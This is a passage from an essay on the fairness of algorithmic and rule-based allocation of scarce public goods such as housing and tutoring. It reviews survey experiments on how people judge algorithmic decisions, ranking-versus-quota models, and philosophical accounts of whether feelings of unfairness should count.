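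These are reasonable worries, but hiding a ten-year wait doesn't shorten it, and people who know about it can at least make other plans. Knowing their place in line also helps people only if they are in the right queue. A man whom the model puts in the services-only queue could be first in line and still never get a flat. He would want to know why he was put in that queue, a decision that doesn't depend on arrival order.

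Only two of the 13 policymakers had been homeless, so the interviews say little about what applicants would prefer.

### When homes run short

However a city measures need, it must still decide whether the highest category should take every home. In their comparison of strict ranking and group shares, Moon and Guha concentrate on what happens when supply falls. Suppose a city has 20 urgent, 30 serious and 50 moderate cases. Under shares, it reserves 50% of its homes for the urgent group, 30% for the serious and 20% for the moderate. Each person's chance of a home is then:

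| Rule and supply | Urgent | Serious | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, 35 homes | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Ranking, 15 homes | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Shares, 35 homes | 87.5% | 35% | 14% |
| Shares, 15 homes | 37.5% | 15% | 6% |

If the city loses 20 homes, the serious group loses 15 of them under ranking and the urgent group loses 5. People in the serious group go from an even chance of getting a home to none, although their circumstances haven't changed. Under shares, the urgent group loses 10 homes, the serious group 6 and the moderate group 4. As long as there are no more than 40 homes, an urgent applicant is still two and a half times as likely to get one as a serious applicant. With 40, everyone in the urgent group has a home, so any more homes only improve the other groups' chances.

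Ranking can also create unintended gaps between groups. Moon and Guha used figures from Toronto's shelters to model a rule that houses families before single adults. Refugees are more likely than non-refugees to be in families, so they benefit even though refugee status isn't part of the rule. If there are homes for 5% of the shelter population, a refugee has a 5.5% chance of being housed and a non-refugee has a 4.4% chance. When the researchers instead reserved 70% of homes for families and 30% for single adults, the refugees' relative advantage fell from 26% to 13%.

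Moon and Guha argue that people in line experience the ratio between the two groups' chances, so non-refugees would see refugees as having a 26% better chance, even if an official might dismiss the gap of 1.1 percentage points. But Moon and Guha did not ask anyone in a shelter, and applicants would seldom know either figure. Applicants might notice who moves out of the shelter, but a difference between 5.5% and 4.4% would be hard to spot among a few dozen acquaintances.

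The case for strict ranking is that allocating homes by shares leaves some of the neediest people without one. With 15 homes, the city gives half to people in less urgent need while more than 12 urgent applicants stay on the street. Some of them may die there, and keeping the ratios between the groups steady would not make up for those deaths. Even with 35 homes, two or three urgent applicants go without while seven applicants in moderate need get homes.

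This argument is strong when the score identifies the people in greatest danger. It was much weaker in Los Angeles under the old survey. If a score is little better than a guess, many of the people ranked as urgent are no worse off than those ranked below them, and strict ranking denies people housing for no good reason.

### Does a more accurate score help?

A better score would strengthen the case for ranking, but it can also widen the gap between groups. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, consider two groups whose average need differs. When places are very scarce, the ratio between the groups' chances, D, grows roughly as

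D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

where t is the cut-off score, which rises as places become scarcer, ρ is how accurately the score ranks people, from 0 to 1, and Δ is the gap in average need. Because the three are multiplied together, accuracy matters more when places are scarce.

Suppose the groups are the same size, need follows a bell curve in each, and the first group's average is half a standard deviation higher. In their model, the chances of a home for the first and second groups are:

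| | Weak score (ρ = 0.4) | Perfect score (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Homes for 20% of people | 23% and 17% | 27% and 13% |
| Homes for 2% of people | 2.5% and 1.5% | 3.1% and 0.9% |

With the weak score and homes for 20%, the first group's chance of getting a home is 1.3 times the second's. With a perfect score and homes for only 2%, it is over three times the second's. Some people in the second group get homes because of random errors in the weak score, and a perfect score has no such errors.

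Moon and colleagues added random noise to existing risk scores and found the same pattern in Canadian child welfare cases and American breast cancer records. They did not test for the pattern in housing, or compare a real agency before and after it improved its tool.

Whether the wider gap is a problem depends on its cause. In the cancer data, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of death, so an accurate ranking would give them more of the scarce treatment. Allocation by need is supposed to do that, so "trap" seems the wrong word. The word fits better when the gap comes from something other than need, such as one group's reluctance to admit drug use. Measuring such a score more precisely will only exclude that group more reliably. The revised Los Angeles survey and the Allegheny tool were both meant to predict danger better, and both reduced racial gaps in scores, so greater accuracy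 needn't increase inequality in practice.

Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies test how the ratio would change if their budgets shrank. If it would change a lot, an agency could add homes, or treat everyone within a broad band of scores as equal and draw lots among them. The Los Angeles rule for people scoring 8 or more already creates such a band, but staff use other factors to choose among the people in it. A draw would give the man with a score of 9 the same chance as a woman with 16, which is hard to defend unless the score is inaccurate.

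## Survey experiments: how people judge an algorithm that allocates

Boston's parents were reacting at once to an optimiser, the officials who used it, the short notice and the hours they stood to lose. Survey experiments can separate such influences. Researchers describe an imaginary decision in a short text called a vignette, give different versions to randomly assigned groups, and compare the answers. If the versions differ in only one detail, that detail probably explains any clear difference between the groups' answers.

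### Tutors for pupils who have fallen behind

Most of these experiments compare an algorithm only with human judgement, but public bodies also use lotteries, fixed rules and requests from people who want help. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, compared a predictive algorithm with all of these. In November 2021 they surveyed 5,606 people from a nationally representative American panel. Their main results cover the 4,378 who were or had been parents of schoolchildren.

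In the vignette, a school district can pay for one-to-one tutors for only 15% of the pupils who have fallen behind. Each participant read that the district currently chose among ninth-graders, who are about 14, in one of four ways:

- School counsellors used their judgement and their personal knowledge of pupils.
- Parents asked for a tutor if they thought their child needed one and they couldn't afford to pay.
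- Counsellors applied a fixed cut-off for test scores and family income.
- The district held a lottery, with better odds for pupils in academic and financial need.

The district was considering switching to a predictor trained on ten years of records to identify pupils likely to fail ninth grade. Counsellors would assign tutors to the pupils it recommended. Participants said which of the two methods was fairer.

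A majority of parents chose the predictor in every comparison: 81% called it fairer than the lottery, 61% preferred it to the fixed cut-off, and only 54% to 56% preferred it to counsellors or to parents' requests. Nobody compared the four existing methods with one another, so these figures show only how each did against the predictor.

Many parents were also unsure. They rated fairness on a scale from 1 (the existing method is definitely fairer) to 5 (the predictor is definitely fairer), with 3 meaning "I'm not sure". Their average rating was 3.57 when they compared the predictor with the lottery and no higher than 3.17 when they compared it with the other methods.

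Johnson and Zhang asked parents to explain their choices, coded 422 of the answers by hand and used a language model to code the rest. Almost all the parents who mentioned how precisely a method picked out needy pupils thought more precision was better. They disliked the lottery because it might give a tutor to a pupil who didn't need one and miss a pupil who did. These parents mostly saw lotteries as wasteful, though scholars often defend them as fair because they favour no one. Parents might judge a lottery more favourably if the pupils had equal needs, but the vignette did not include that case.

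These parents saw efficiency as part of fairness, at least when it meant getting help to the children who needed it most. The shortest-first rule in the benefits office instead lowers the average wait, and people who approve of accurate targeting won't necessarily approve of that.

Parents disagreed much more about what kind of knowledge the district should use. Among those with a college degree, 70% thought the predictor was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those with a high school education or less. Among liberals, 62% thought so, compared with 32% of conservatives. More educated parents were also more likely to prefer the predictor to counsellors, but political views made no clear difference to that preference. Neither the parents' race nor the racial make-up of the imaginary district had a consistent effect. The lottery was unpopular in every educational and political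 group.

Johnson and Zhang had expected the opposite pattern for education. Earlier research had found that schools respond more readily to well-off parents, so less advantaged parents had reason to distrust a system based on requests. Yet they were the ones who considered it fair, even though it would probably leave their own children worse off if the earlier research is right.

The written answers help to explain this. Parents who preferred the predictor liked that it ignored who the pupil was. Those who preferred people thought it would miss something important. "The predictive model doesn't SEE what's going on. A person does," wrote one conservative parent. Others argued that a parent who asks for help will make sure the child uses it.

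Participants then read that the district had adopted the predictor and noticed a year later that it wrongly rated pupils who had moved often as low need, because it had no records from their old schools. Many of these pupils came from poorer families, and the model had never recommended a tutor for any of them.

After this, 43% of parents said the district should use the predictor, whereas 63% had earlier called it fairer. These figures answer different questions, and a parent can think a method fairer without wanting the district to adopt it. But of the parents who had first called the predictor fairer, 37% now opposed using it. Among these parents, the share was about 44% for those with a high school education or less and 34% for college graduates. Those with incomes under $30,000 were also more likely to oppose using it than those earning over $100,000.

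The people most like the victims therefore objected most, and those with more influence over school boards were easier to reassure. However, participants read only about the predictor's bias. They might have been more forgiving if they had also read that confident parents tend to get more from schools.

### Winning, losing and being told why

The parents in that survey judged a method before it had produced any results. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) instead gave each of 929 German participants a result and then asked whether it was fair. The sample was close to representative of Germany in age, sex and education.

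Participants responded to four scenarios in which an AI system allocated tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens or kindergarten places. In each, they entered their preferences and waited while a screen falsely showed that 40 other people were taking part. They then learned whether the AI had given them what they wanted or an alternative. Each participant got what they wanted in two scenarios, chosen at random, and an alternative in the others.

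The researchers also varied the explanation participants received. Some got none, some got a short list of the factors the AI had considered, and others got a technical description of the optimisation, a diagram of a neural network and a table of what everyone had asked for. Participants rated each task on a scale from entirely human to entirely mechanical.

The table shows how much each feature changed fairness ratings on scales from 1 to 5. The second row compares people whose views of the task differed by one standard deviation, about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

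| | Fairness of the procedure | Fairness of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting what one wanted | +0.83 | +1.44 |
| Seeing the task as more mechanical | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Short or technical explanation | no effect | no effect |

Outcome favourability was by far the strongest influence. Winners rated the procedure higher than losers did by about a fifth of the scale's range, although both groups had gone through the same one. At that rate, if a housing office had homes for 20% of its applicants one year and 60% the next, the average rating of its procedure would rise by about 0.3 points even if the procedure stayed the same.

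The kind of task had a small but consistent effect. People thought the AI was fairer when the task seemed mechanical, and this affected their view of the result more when they had lost.

Explanations made no difference, and the statistical evidence was strongly against an effect. They also didn't help losers more than winners, although Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding that procedure matters more when the outcome is bad suggests they might have. But both explanations described how the AI worked, and neither told participants why they in particular had missed out. Individual reasons have raised perceived fairness in other research. Participants also had no chance to correct a mistake or ask for a review. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that a general description of an algorithm will placate people, but it provides little evidence about personal reasons or appeals.

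The experiment also can't show whether people mind losing to an AI more than losing to a person, because the AI made every decision.

### Impartial, but not always preferred

In the first study in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022), 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager decided whom to hire and one where an AI did. Participants rated which would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI). The average was 4.18, toward the AI, but 76.7% of participants wanted the human to decide about them.

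They also thought the human would give them a better chance of getting the job. One participant said that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". People may well approve of impartiality in general and still hope that someone will make an exception for them.

In the second study, 369 people chose between an AI described as impartial and a human who favoured applicants with certain characteristics, in cases of hiring, layoffs, university admissions and loans. When the human's bias would help them, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it would hurt them and 37% when they didn't know which it would do. However, the researchers asked which procedure people would prefer if they wanted to secure the job or loan, so the answers don't show what they considered fair.

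The third study made the bias less explicit. Participants imagined applying for a management job from either a respected position or one that others in their industry looked down on. In the respected group, 19.3% wanted an AI to interview them, compared with 41.4% in the other group, so most participants chose the human even when they could expect prejudice.

Results from larger surveys differ on whether people prefer a human or an algorithm to decide. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found that a strong majority chose human decision-makers in representative samples from six countries. But *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found that people were about equally divided, and that a little information about the algorithm made many of them favour it more but didn't change the views of many others.

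In *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to decide, but they rated human decisions more favourably. Preferring an algorithm in advance therefore doesn't guarantee satisfaction with its decisions. Participants' ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas about fairness.

A public body can also let a person decide with an algorithm's help, as most of the Los Angeles housing policymakers wanted. German researchers tested this with vignettes about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People gave the highest fairness ratings when a human played a large part in using the algorithm's prediction, and the lowest when the algorithm decided alone.

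### Why the answers differ

The findings conflict partly because researchers compare algorithms with different alternatives. Johnson and Zhang's predictor compared much more favourably with a lottery than with a counsellor. Claudy and colleagues' first study compared the AI with a "skilled and experienced" manager, which is a stronger alternative than an overworked clerk. A survey that finds people in favour of algorithms and one that finds them against may both be accurate for the alternatives they used.

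The vignettes also differed in how much humans were involved. In the tutoring vignette, counsellors would still assign tutors based on the predictor's recommendations, so some parents may have pictured a person checking them. In Claudy and colleagues' admissions vignette, the program made every decision without human input.

Whose case is being decided also matters. Claudy and colleagues' participants imagined their own applications, whereas the parents judged how a fictional district should treat other people's children, so they had no reason to hope that charm would help.

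The details of a vignette may also determine which qualities people think about. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues found that when people consider who should prioritise patients, they judge computer programs and human staff mainly on four qualities: agency, emotional experience, freedom from bias and freedom from error. A vignette about a prejudiced admissions officer draws attention to bias, while one about a frightened patient probably draws attention to emotional experience, on which a program will do worse. The scenarios used by Kaiser and colleagues typically involved serious risks, which may partly explain why their participants chose humans.

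The effects of particular features are more consistent than the overall preference. Favourable outcomes strongly raised fairness ratings in Esch and colleagues' experiment, and self-interest also influenced answers in *Ruled by robots* and in Claudy and colleagues' studies. Support for the predictor was about 25 percentage points higher when the alternative was a lottery than when it was counsellors or parents' requests. When a human's bias was unfavourable rather than favourable, the share choosing the AI was 44 points higher if the vignette stated the bias outright and 22 points higher if it only implied it. These last figures measure choices, not ratings of fairness.

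The type of task has a much smaller effect, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Some explanations raise perceived fairness, some lower it and some have no effect. Using an algorithm instead of a person does not reliably make an allocation seem fairer or less fair.

### Imagined decisions and real ones

Esch and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their vignette study knew the AI's decisions wouldn't affect them. A person who loses a kindergarten place may have to give up a job, so the effect of losing could be much larger in real life. But participants rated the procedure seconds after hearing the result, whereas some real applicants may calm down after a few weeks.

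People may also react differently when they are bystanders. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) reports that observers felt less outrage when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They were more forgiving still when told how the AI had learned its bias from past data. In the tutoring survey, too, parents who were less likely to suffer from the predictor's bias objected to it less. An agency that tests reactions to its allocator on the general public could therefore underestimate how angry applicants will be.

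Some experiments measure behaviour as well as stated opinions. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which more than 6,000 participants could spend their own money to punish a human or machine that had treated them unfairly. They punished unfair machines just as often as unfair humans, even though a machine can't feel the loss. Perhaps people are lenient towards an algorithm only when its decisions hurt someone else, but these experiments don't settle that because they tested a different kind of unfairness from the loan study.

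The vignettes also leave out most of the trade-off between fairness and efficiency. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) distinguishes between preferring a human even though algorithms perform better and preferring one without clear evidence about performance. A vignette that doesn't mention performance can detect only the second preference. Johnson and Zhang asked participants which method would save the district more time, but didn't tell them how many more pupils would pass. A parent who prefers counsellors might change her mind if the predictor would keep another hundred children from repeating a year.

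Researchers can put such information into a survey. *Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) examined how preferences change when one kind of decider is more accurate, faster or cheaper, but it asked about decisions affecting the respondent's own welfare. People more easily accept a faster answer for themselves than a shorter average wait that requires them to go last. A survey about food assistance asked people to weigh efficiency against fairness directly, so its answers show how much of one they would give up for the other, instead of giving a rating.

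When researchers add figures, the way they present them can change people's priorities, as Kube and colleagues found when studying choices between homeless households. A survey can therefore show how people respond to a particular description, but the same people might answer differently after hearing a neighbour's complaint or reading a newspaper report.

A field experiment would avoid many of these problems. A city could randomly assign some offices to rank applicants with a new predictor and others to keep the old rule, then compare how many people were served, how long they waited, and how many appealed or gave up. To separate dislike of the allocator from disappointment at losing, it could ask applicants about fairness before they knew their result and again several months afterwards, and compare those who were turned down under each rule.

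No experiment seems to have measured both perceived fairness and efficiency in the allocation of a scarce public resource. The nearest example comes from an Alibaba warehouse, where either a computer terminal or a human manager gave workers lists of items to collect. Workers who used the terminal thought their lists were fairer and collected items almost 20% more efficiently. This result may not apply to public housing, because an applicant who misses out on a flat may wait years for another, while a worker with an awkward list soon gets a new one.

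## Whether a feeling of unfairness should count

Suppose Helen, the applicant for a subsidised flat in the earlier example, is furious to hear that a neighbour got one after a much shorter wait. The neighbour has a disabled child, and the housing office's rule puts such families first. The office applied the rule correctly but never told Helen about it. A survey could measure her anger but could not determine how much it should matter.

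There are four main answers. Welfarists, who judge a policy only by how well people's lives go, count Helen's anger as a cost. Relationalists think public bodies owe people respect and need their acceptance, so they worry that she feels slighted. Contractualists ask whether a decision can be justified to each person it affects, so they treat her anger as a possible sign that this decision can't be justified to her. Sceptics give her anger little weight because people's sense of fairness often reflects self-interest, prejudice or ignorance.

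### Anger as a cost

In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell (2003) argue that only well-being should count in public policy, and they define it to include anything people value. If Helen feels worse because a later applicant went first, her feeling counts, just as someone's enjoyment of art or wine does, and its weight depends on how much it matters to her. But they give no weight to fairness as a separate principle. If letting a later applicant go first saved time, and nobody minded and it did no other harm, they would have no reason to object.

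Anger also has costs beyond the distress itself. Boston's parents forced the district to give up its new timetable, along with the savings.

Kaplow and Shavell's most striking argument is about cases in which everyone is in the same position. Suppose the five people from the benefits office come back every week for five weeks, and each takes every place in the line once, including the front place with the forty-minute case. Over the five weeks, each person waits 190 minutes if cases are taken in order of arrival, and 50 if short cases go first. Insisting on arrival order as a matter of principle would make all five wait 140 minutes longer, and Kaplow and Shavell ask to whom that would be fair. They admit that such symmetry is rare, but point out that familiar moral tests, such as the Golden Rule, require us to judge a rule as if we might be in anyone's place.

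In a real office, the same people may have complicated cases and go last every time. Kaplow and Shavell allow separate judgements about how well-being should be distributed, so a welfarist can give extra weight to these people's well-being.

Welfarists have more trouble with a majority that resents help for a group it dislikes. Suppose a city plans 50 flats for people leaving prison, and each flat would do 1,000 units of good. If the plan annoys 200,000 residents by 0.3 units each, their total annoyance of 60,000 units outweighs the 50,000 units of good.

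A welfarist can reply that the annoyance would fade, or that former prisoners deserve extra weight because they are worse off. Neither reply works if the majority is large and bitter enough. Leaving hostile feelings out of the sum would be safer. *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?* (Hoffman and O'Shea, 2002) describes theorists who count only some preferences as morally relevant, and Kaplow and Shavell say that their main argument would hold under a different definition of well-being. But someone would then have to decide which feelings to exclude, and couldn't do so by adding up well-being.

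People who have learned to expect little pose the opposite problem, because passing them over seems to do less harm each time. Welfarists have a better reply to this problem. Staying in a damp flat harms a family's health whether or not they complain, and the clinic's Black patients lost time even though they couldn't see why. Welfarists count these losses, but not any further wrong in how they were distributed.

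Hoffman and O'Shea review psychological research suggesting that people sometimes don't want legal decisions made on an economic basis. This complicates the case for maximizing total benefit, because if all preferences count, so does a preference against being sorted that way.

### Respect and acceptance

Relationalists start from Tyler's findings that people care how an authority treats them as well as what they get. The philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel explains in *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures?* (Blog of the APA, 2024) how they turn this into a moral argument about courts. People need self-respect to carry out any plan of life, and self-respect depends partly on respect from the community. Defendants who think a court has treated them unfairly feel that society has denied them that respect, and become less likely to regard the courts as legitimate or obey the law.

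This gives procedures a value apart from the results they produce. Ronald Dworkin held that procedures matter because they prevent wrong verdicts. Denise Meyerson, a relationalist, objects that it would seem wrong to convict someone without a proper hearing even if the evidence left no doubt. Similarly, an applicant far below the cut-off might deserve a chance to explain her situation even if nothing she could say would get her a flat. Morin-Martel notes that Dworkin could reply that our intuitions about hopeless cases may carry over from ordinary ones, where a hearing can change the result.

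The argument seems to apply to a housing office, since Helen can't take her application to a competitor. It also applies to AI. Morin-Martel concludes that even if a predictive tool made judges more accurate and no less fair, its benefits would have to be weighed against its effect on how defendants perceive the procedure.

But a body that depends on public acceptance could end up favoring the people who complain most. If the 200,000 residents threaten to stop cooperating with the city, the city seems to have a reason to drop the flats for former prisoners. Relationalists can answer that former prisoners need self-respect too, and that the residents would keep theirs if the flats went ahead. The residents' complaint also differs from Helen's, because she wants the office to treat her as a member of the community, while they want it to treat former prisoners as less than members.

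Relationalists have a harder time dealing with low expectations. People who have never known an office to explain anything may accept the lack of explanation as normal. The best reply is that their acceptance means little unless they know what the office is doing and could object. This is sensible, but it makes informed acceptance the standard, which no survey of current feelings can measure.

### A reason for the person who loses

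Contractualists compare policies by the strongest complaint any one person has against each, and choose the policy for which that complaint is weakest. They don't add up gains and losses across people. The 200,000 annoyed residents therefore have no case, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as a homeless person's.

This approach doesn't always protect the person who is overtaken. If the benefits office takes cases in arrival order, the last person waits 55 minutes for a five-minute answer. That person arguably has a stronger complaint than the woman who waits 20 minutes when short cases go first.

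Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that people who lose are owed a true reason to accept the result. In a lottery between equal claims, the reason is that the loser could easily have won. Suppose two 50-year-olds need the same indivisible good, and an official gives it to the one who drew the lower number in a Dutch university lottery decades ago. Neither remembers the numbers, so each seems to have an even chance. But the loser's high number had sent him to Groningen instead of Amsterdam. With a low number, he would have had different friends and partners and become quite a different person. Spiekermann therefore thinks "you could easily have won" is a poor reason to give him, and that the official should toss a coin.

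This may be too subtle for a housing office. Many people who lose out would probably be satisfied that nobody had chosen the numbers to favour anyone. But the general requirement is useful because it rules out made-up reasons. Contractualists can combine it with John Rawls's demand for publicity, that the rules of public institutions be open to the people who live under them.

For contractualists, a feeling of unfairness matters mainly as evidence of unfair treatment. Morin-Martel cites Natalie Stoljar's argument that when members of a marginalised group share a perception of unfair treatment, their shared perception is good evidence that the treatment is unfair, though other evidence can outweigh it. Many Black Americans believe that the justice system treats them unfairly, and studies of police stops, pretrial detention and charges support that belief. Many supporters of the January 6 rioters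 believed that prosecutors had treated the rioters more harshly than people arrested in the protests after George Floyd's death, but an analysis of court records found no such disparity.

On a contractualist view, a schedule can be unjustifiable even if people expect so little that nobody complains. But officials who rely on complaints will not notice that it is unjustifiable.

Officials owe Helen an explanation even if they have checked the records and found nothing wrong, because giving reasons after a decision shows respect to someone who has to live with the result. This reasoning, which draws on Spiekermann's argument, is a reply to the possible objection that a feeling of unfairness becomes irrelevant once the records have been checked.

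### Why one might discount the feeling

In the survey experiments, people rated the same procedure as fairer when they had won, so a complaint about the procedure may be about losing. Prejudice and ignorance also distort people's judgement. If an allocator gives much weight to such feelings of unfairness, it will help people who resent others' good fortune or misunderstand the rule.

Kaplow and Shavell think fairness appeals to us so strongly because we absorb norms, such as keeping promises, that make everyday life go better. They think we then wrongly treat these norms as principles for public policy. Taking turns could be another such norm. It prevents fights at a bus stop, but that doesn't mean a hospital should use it.

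People's moral judgements can also do harm when they are built into an allocator. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, warns designers who train systems on public or expert preferences with the example of the committee that decided who in Seattle would get dialysis in the 1960s. The committee relied heavily on social worth, especially economic status, so its decisions reflected its members' own values and biases.

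Sceptics who think a feeling of unfairness should not count can ignore residents who object to flats for former prisoners. When people don't complain because they expect little, sceptics can still check the records. The danger is that they will ignore sound complaints too. Many service providers in Los Angeles doubted the vulnerability survey, and county records confirmed their doubts. Officials who had dismissed these doubts as mere perception would have missed an accurate warning.

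The providers had seen many clients take the survey and did not stand to get a flat themselves, which is a good reason to give their opinion more weight than that of an angry applicant who knows one neighbour. So officials can't dismiss a feeling of unfairness until they have asked who has it and what those people know.

### Claims and lotteries

All four answers need an account of fairness that is separate from the feeling of it. One of the most influential comes from the philosopher John Broome. He calls a reason to give someone a good a "claim" only if it is a duty owed to that person. A sick woman may have a claim to a kidney because she needs it. Her employer's profits may be another reason to treat her, but they don't strengthen her claim.

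Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so it depends on how people fare relative to one another. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, on this view, if two people have equal claims to one flat, the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither. That would usually be a terrible waste, so the benefit of housing someone outweighs the unfairness. Tossing a coin is then better than simply choosing, because it at least treats the two equally by giving them the same chance.

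Fairness can be outweighed by other considerations. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that when we must choose between saving five people and saving one, tossing a coin would be the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five without tossing it because so much more good is at stake.

Broome proposes a weighted lottery when claims are unequal. He finds it implausible that an applicant whose claim is slightly weaker should have no chance. Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save his life and another needs it to save a little finger. Even a lottery that gave the first person 999 chances in 1,000 would risk letting him die to save a finger, and Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving him the medicine without a lottery. Piller answers that Broome doesn't recommend a lottery in such a case, because a win for the weaker claim would be so unfair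 that it is fairer to satisfy the stronger claim directly.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to trained predictors. They add that a predictor only estimates the strength of people's claims, so an allocator that always picks the people with the highest scores repeats the predictor's mistakes on the same people. If several agencies use similar models, they may all turn down the same applicants.

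One objection to a lottery is that it gives some places to people who would benefit less. Jain and colleagues tested how much difference this makes, using Swiss records of jobseekers. They assumed that help should go to those who would remain unemployed for at least a year, and that there were places for a quarter of the jobseekers. With 1,000 applicants, the 125 with the highest predicted risk get a place outright, and the next 250 enter a weighted draw for the other 125 places. When places were assigned strictly by score, about 63% went to people who did stay unemployed that long. The draw reduced this success rate by only 0.8%, or about one or two of the 250 places.

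They also tried limiting the lottery to people whom the models classified differently. They trained eleven versions of a model on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all eleven ranked in the top quarter got a place, and the others' chances depended on how many versions had ranked them there. With one type of model, they allocated 32% of the places by lottery, with a loss of 0.2%.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the lost efficiency may be illusory when predictions are so uncertain. In the Swiss data, the loss was real but very small. It could matter more if each place saved a life, or if the scores separated people better. The test also didn't measure how much the help would have improved anyone's prospects.

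A lottery may also fail to make people feel fairly treated. The parents in the tutoring survey strongly preferred a predictor to a lottery, though they were judging pupils with different needs. But with a lottery, the office can truthfully tell applicants close to the cut-off that they could easily have won.

Helen's neighbour had the stronger claim, but Helen had one too, and on Broome's theory it is still unmet. Her anger is therefore misplaced if she thinks the office should have chosen her, but not if she thinks it still owes her something.

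### What institutions already do

People's sense of fairness also differs between institutions. In *Local Justice* (1992), the political theorist Jon Elster studied how bodies such as draft boards and organ transplant programmes allocate scarce goods and burdens. He found that they use many principles, including waiting time, age, status, influence and lotteries, and that a principle accepted in one setting may not be accepted in another.

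Das thinks that designers of algorithms should learn from this work, because they tend to take their objectives from economics. He picks out three of Elster's principles for which predictions are most useful. Suppose there is one place in a programme, and we can measure how well each applicant's life would go on a scale of 0 to 100:

| | Without the place | With the place | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
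| Ida | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Jack | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| Kim | 80 | 95 | 15 |

A homelessness service that puts the greatest need first would choose Ida. A selective school that wants the best final results would choose Kim, even though she gains least. A field hospital that uses its staff where they make the most difference would choose Jack. An optimiser could follow any of these rules, so its designers have to know which one suits the institution.

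Das gives an example of a feeling that may justify a rule. Transplant programmes commonly put sicker patients first, although treating people earlier might produce better results overall. If programmes didn't do this, people would feel that society might abandon them, which Das says is considered harmful to well-being and cohesion. This fear of abandonment deserves more weight than most complaints about a waiting list. Anyone could become very sick, so people who have this fear aren't just defending a place they already have on the list.

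Existing practice is still only a starting point, because a local institution's principles can be bad, as the Seattle committee's were. Das also warns that decisions that each seem just locally can together seriously harm one group. Helen might accept losing this flat but feel differently if a training scheme and a clinic had also put her last for the same reason.

### Soothing people without changing the allocation

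An operator can sometimes make people feel better without changing the allocation. Houston airport did so by lengthening the walk to the baggage hall. Hospitals could order placebo tests, and a housing office could hold sympathetic hearings that never affect who gets a flat.

A welfarist has to count the comfort people get from such a deception as a gain. The usual objection, that people will lose trust if they find out, doesn't apply when the deception is very unlikely to be discovered. Hoffman and O'Shea report that Kaplow and Shavell considered whether officials might need to hide the true basis of their decisions behind a "language of fairness", because citizens have a limited grasp of economic analysis. In their 2003 essay, Kaplow and Shavell say that policy analysis should often address its real objectives openly, but this advice doesn't cover what officials tell the public.

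Sceptics think a feeling of unfairness shouldn't affect the allocation, but it can still cause protests, so calming people down can look like the easiest solution. Hoffman and O'Shea discuss secrecy, handing decisions to bureaucrats and re-educating the public as ways of dealing with people who dislike economic reasoning, and warn that such paternalism can backfire. A sceptic can avoid the problem by ignoring the feeling when allocating resources but still publishing the reasons for the decision.

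The problem for relationalists is that authorities can appear more or less respectful than they are. Morin-Martel cites research by Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep that found little firm evidence that fairer conduct by authorities leads people to perceive more fairness, though they were more hopeful in later reviews. If the link is weak, an office might gain acceptance more easily through a warm manner than through better decisions. Relationalists can reply that people who accept a sham hearing haven't accepted the real procedure, because they don't know what it is.

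Contractualists have the clearest objection, since a false reason doesn't justify anything. Their demand for publicity also suggests a practical standard: the measure should remain acceptable if people learn what the operator is doing and why. The airport walk probably meets this standard, because it deprived nobody of a place and passengers could see how far they were walking. A truthful estimate of the wait easily meets it too. A placebo test doesn't, and neither does a hearing that applicants wrongly think could get them a flat.

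Soothing people also makes it harder for an office to discover its mistakes, even when it involves no lie. Complaints are one way to find mistakes, and people who feel content rarely complain. An office that makes waiting more pleasant should therefore check its records more carefully.

### What Helen is owed

Helen's neighbour would keep the flat under all four answers, but the answers differ in how much weight Helen's anger should have.

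A welfarist weighs Helen's distress, and the chance that she will give up on the office, against the cost of explaining. A letter is cheap, so the office should send one if it is likely to help. If Helen had never heard about the neighbour, a welfarist might prefer to say nothing and avoid upsetting her.

A relationalist gives her anger more weight, because the office's silence suggests that she doesn't matter to it. She needs a reason and a way to question it, even if the letter doesn't make her feel better.

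A contractualist would say that Helen is wrong to object to being overtaken, since the office can justify it to her, but right to object that nobody gave her that justification. The second objection would hold even if she had never noticed. This view seems the most accurate account of her situation, although it leaves out her distress, which a decent office would also want to relieve.

A sceptic gives her anger almost no weight because it comes from ignorance. But her ignorance is also a reason to inform her, since an explanation might remove the anger without changing the allocation.

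In practice, all four support much the same policy for people like Helen. The office should publish its priority rule and explain each decision as far as privacy allows. It can't tell Helen about the neighbour's child, but it can tell her that families with a disabled member go first and how many flats they received that year. It should also let her correct her own file, and it should compare outcomes between groups even when nobody complains.

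The answers diverge if the residents are told honestly why former prisoners are getting flats, understand the reasons, and still object. Contractualists and sceptics would go ahead with the allocation. Relationalists probably would too, because their view doesn't let them win the residents' acceptance by denying former prisoners equal standing. Welfarists who count every preference would first have to find out how angry the residents were.

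## Writing the trade-off into an allocator

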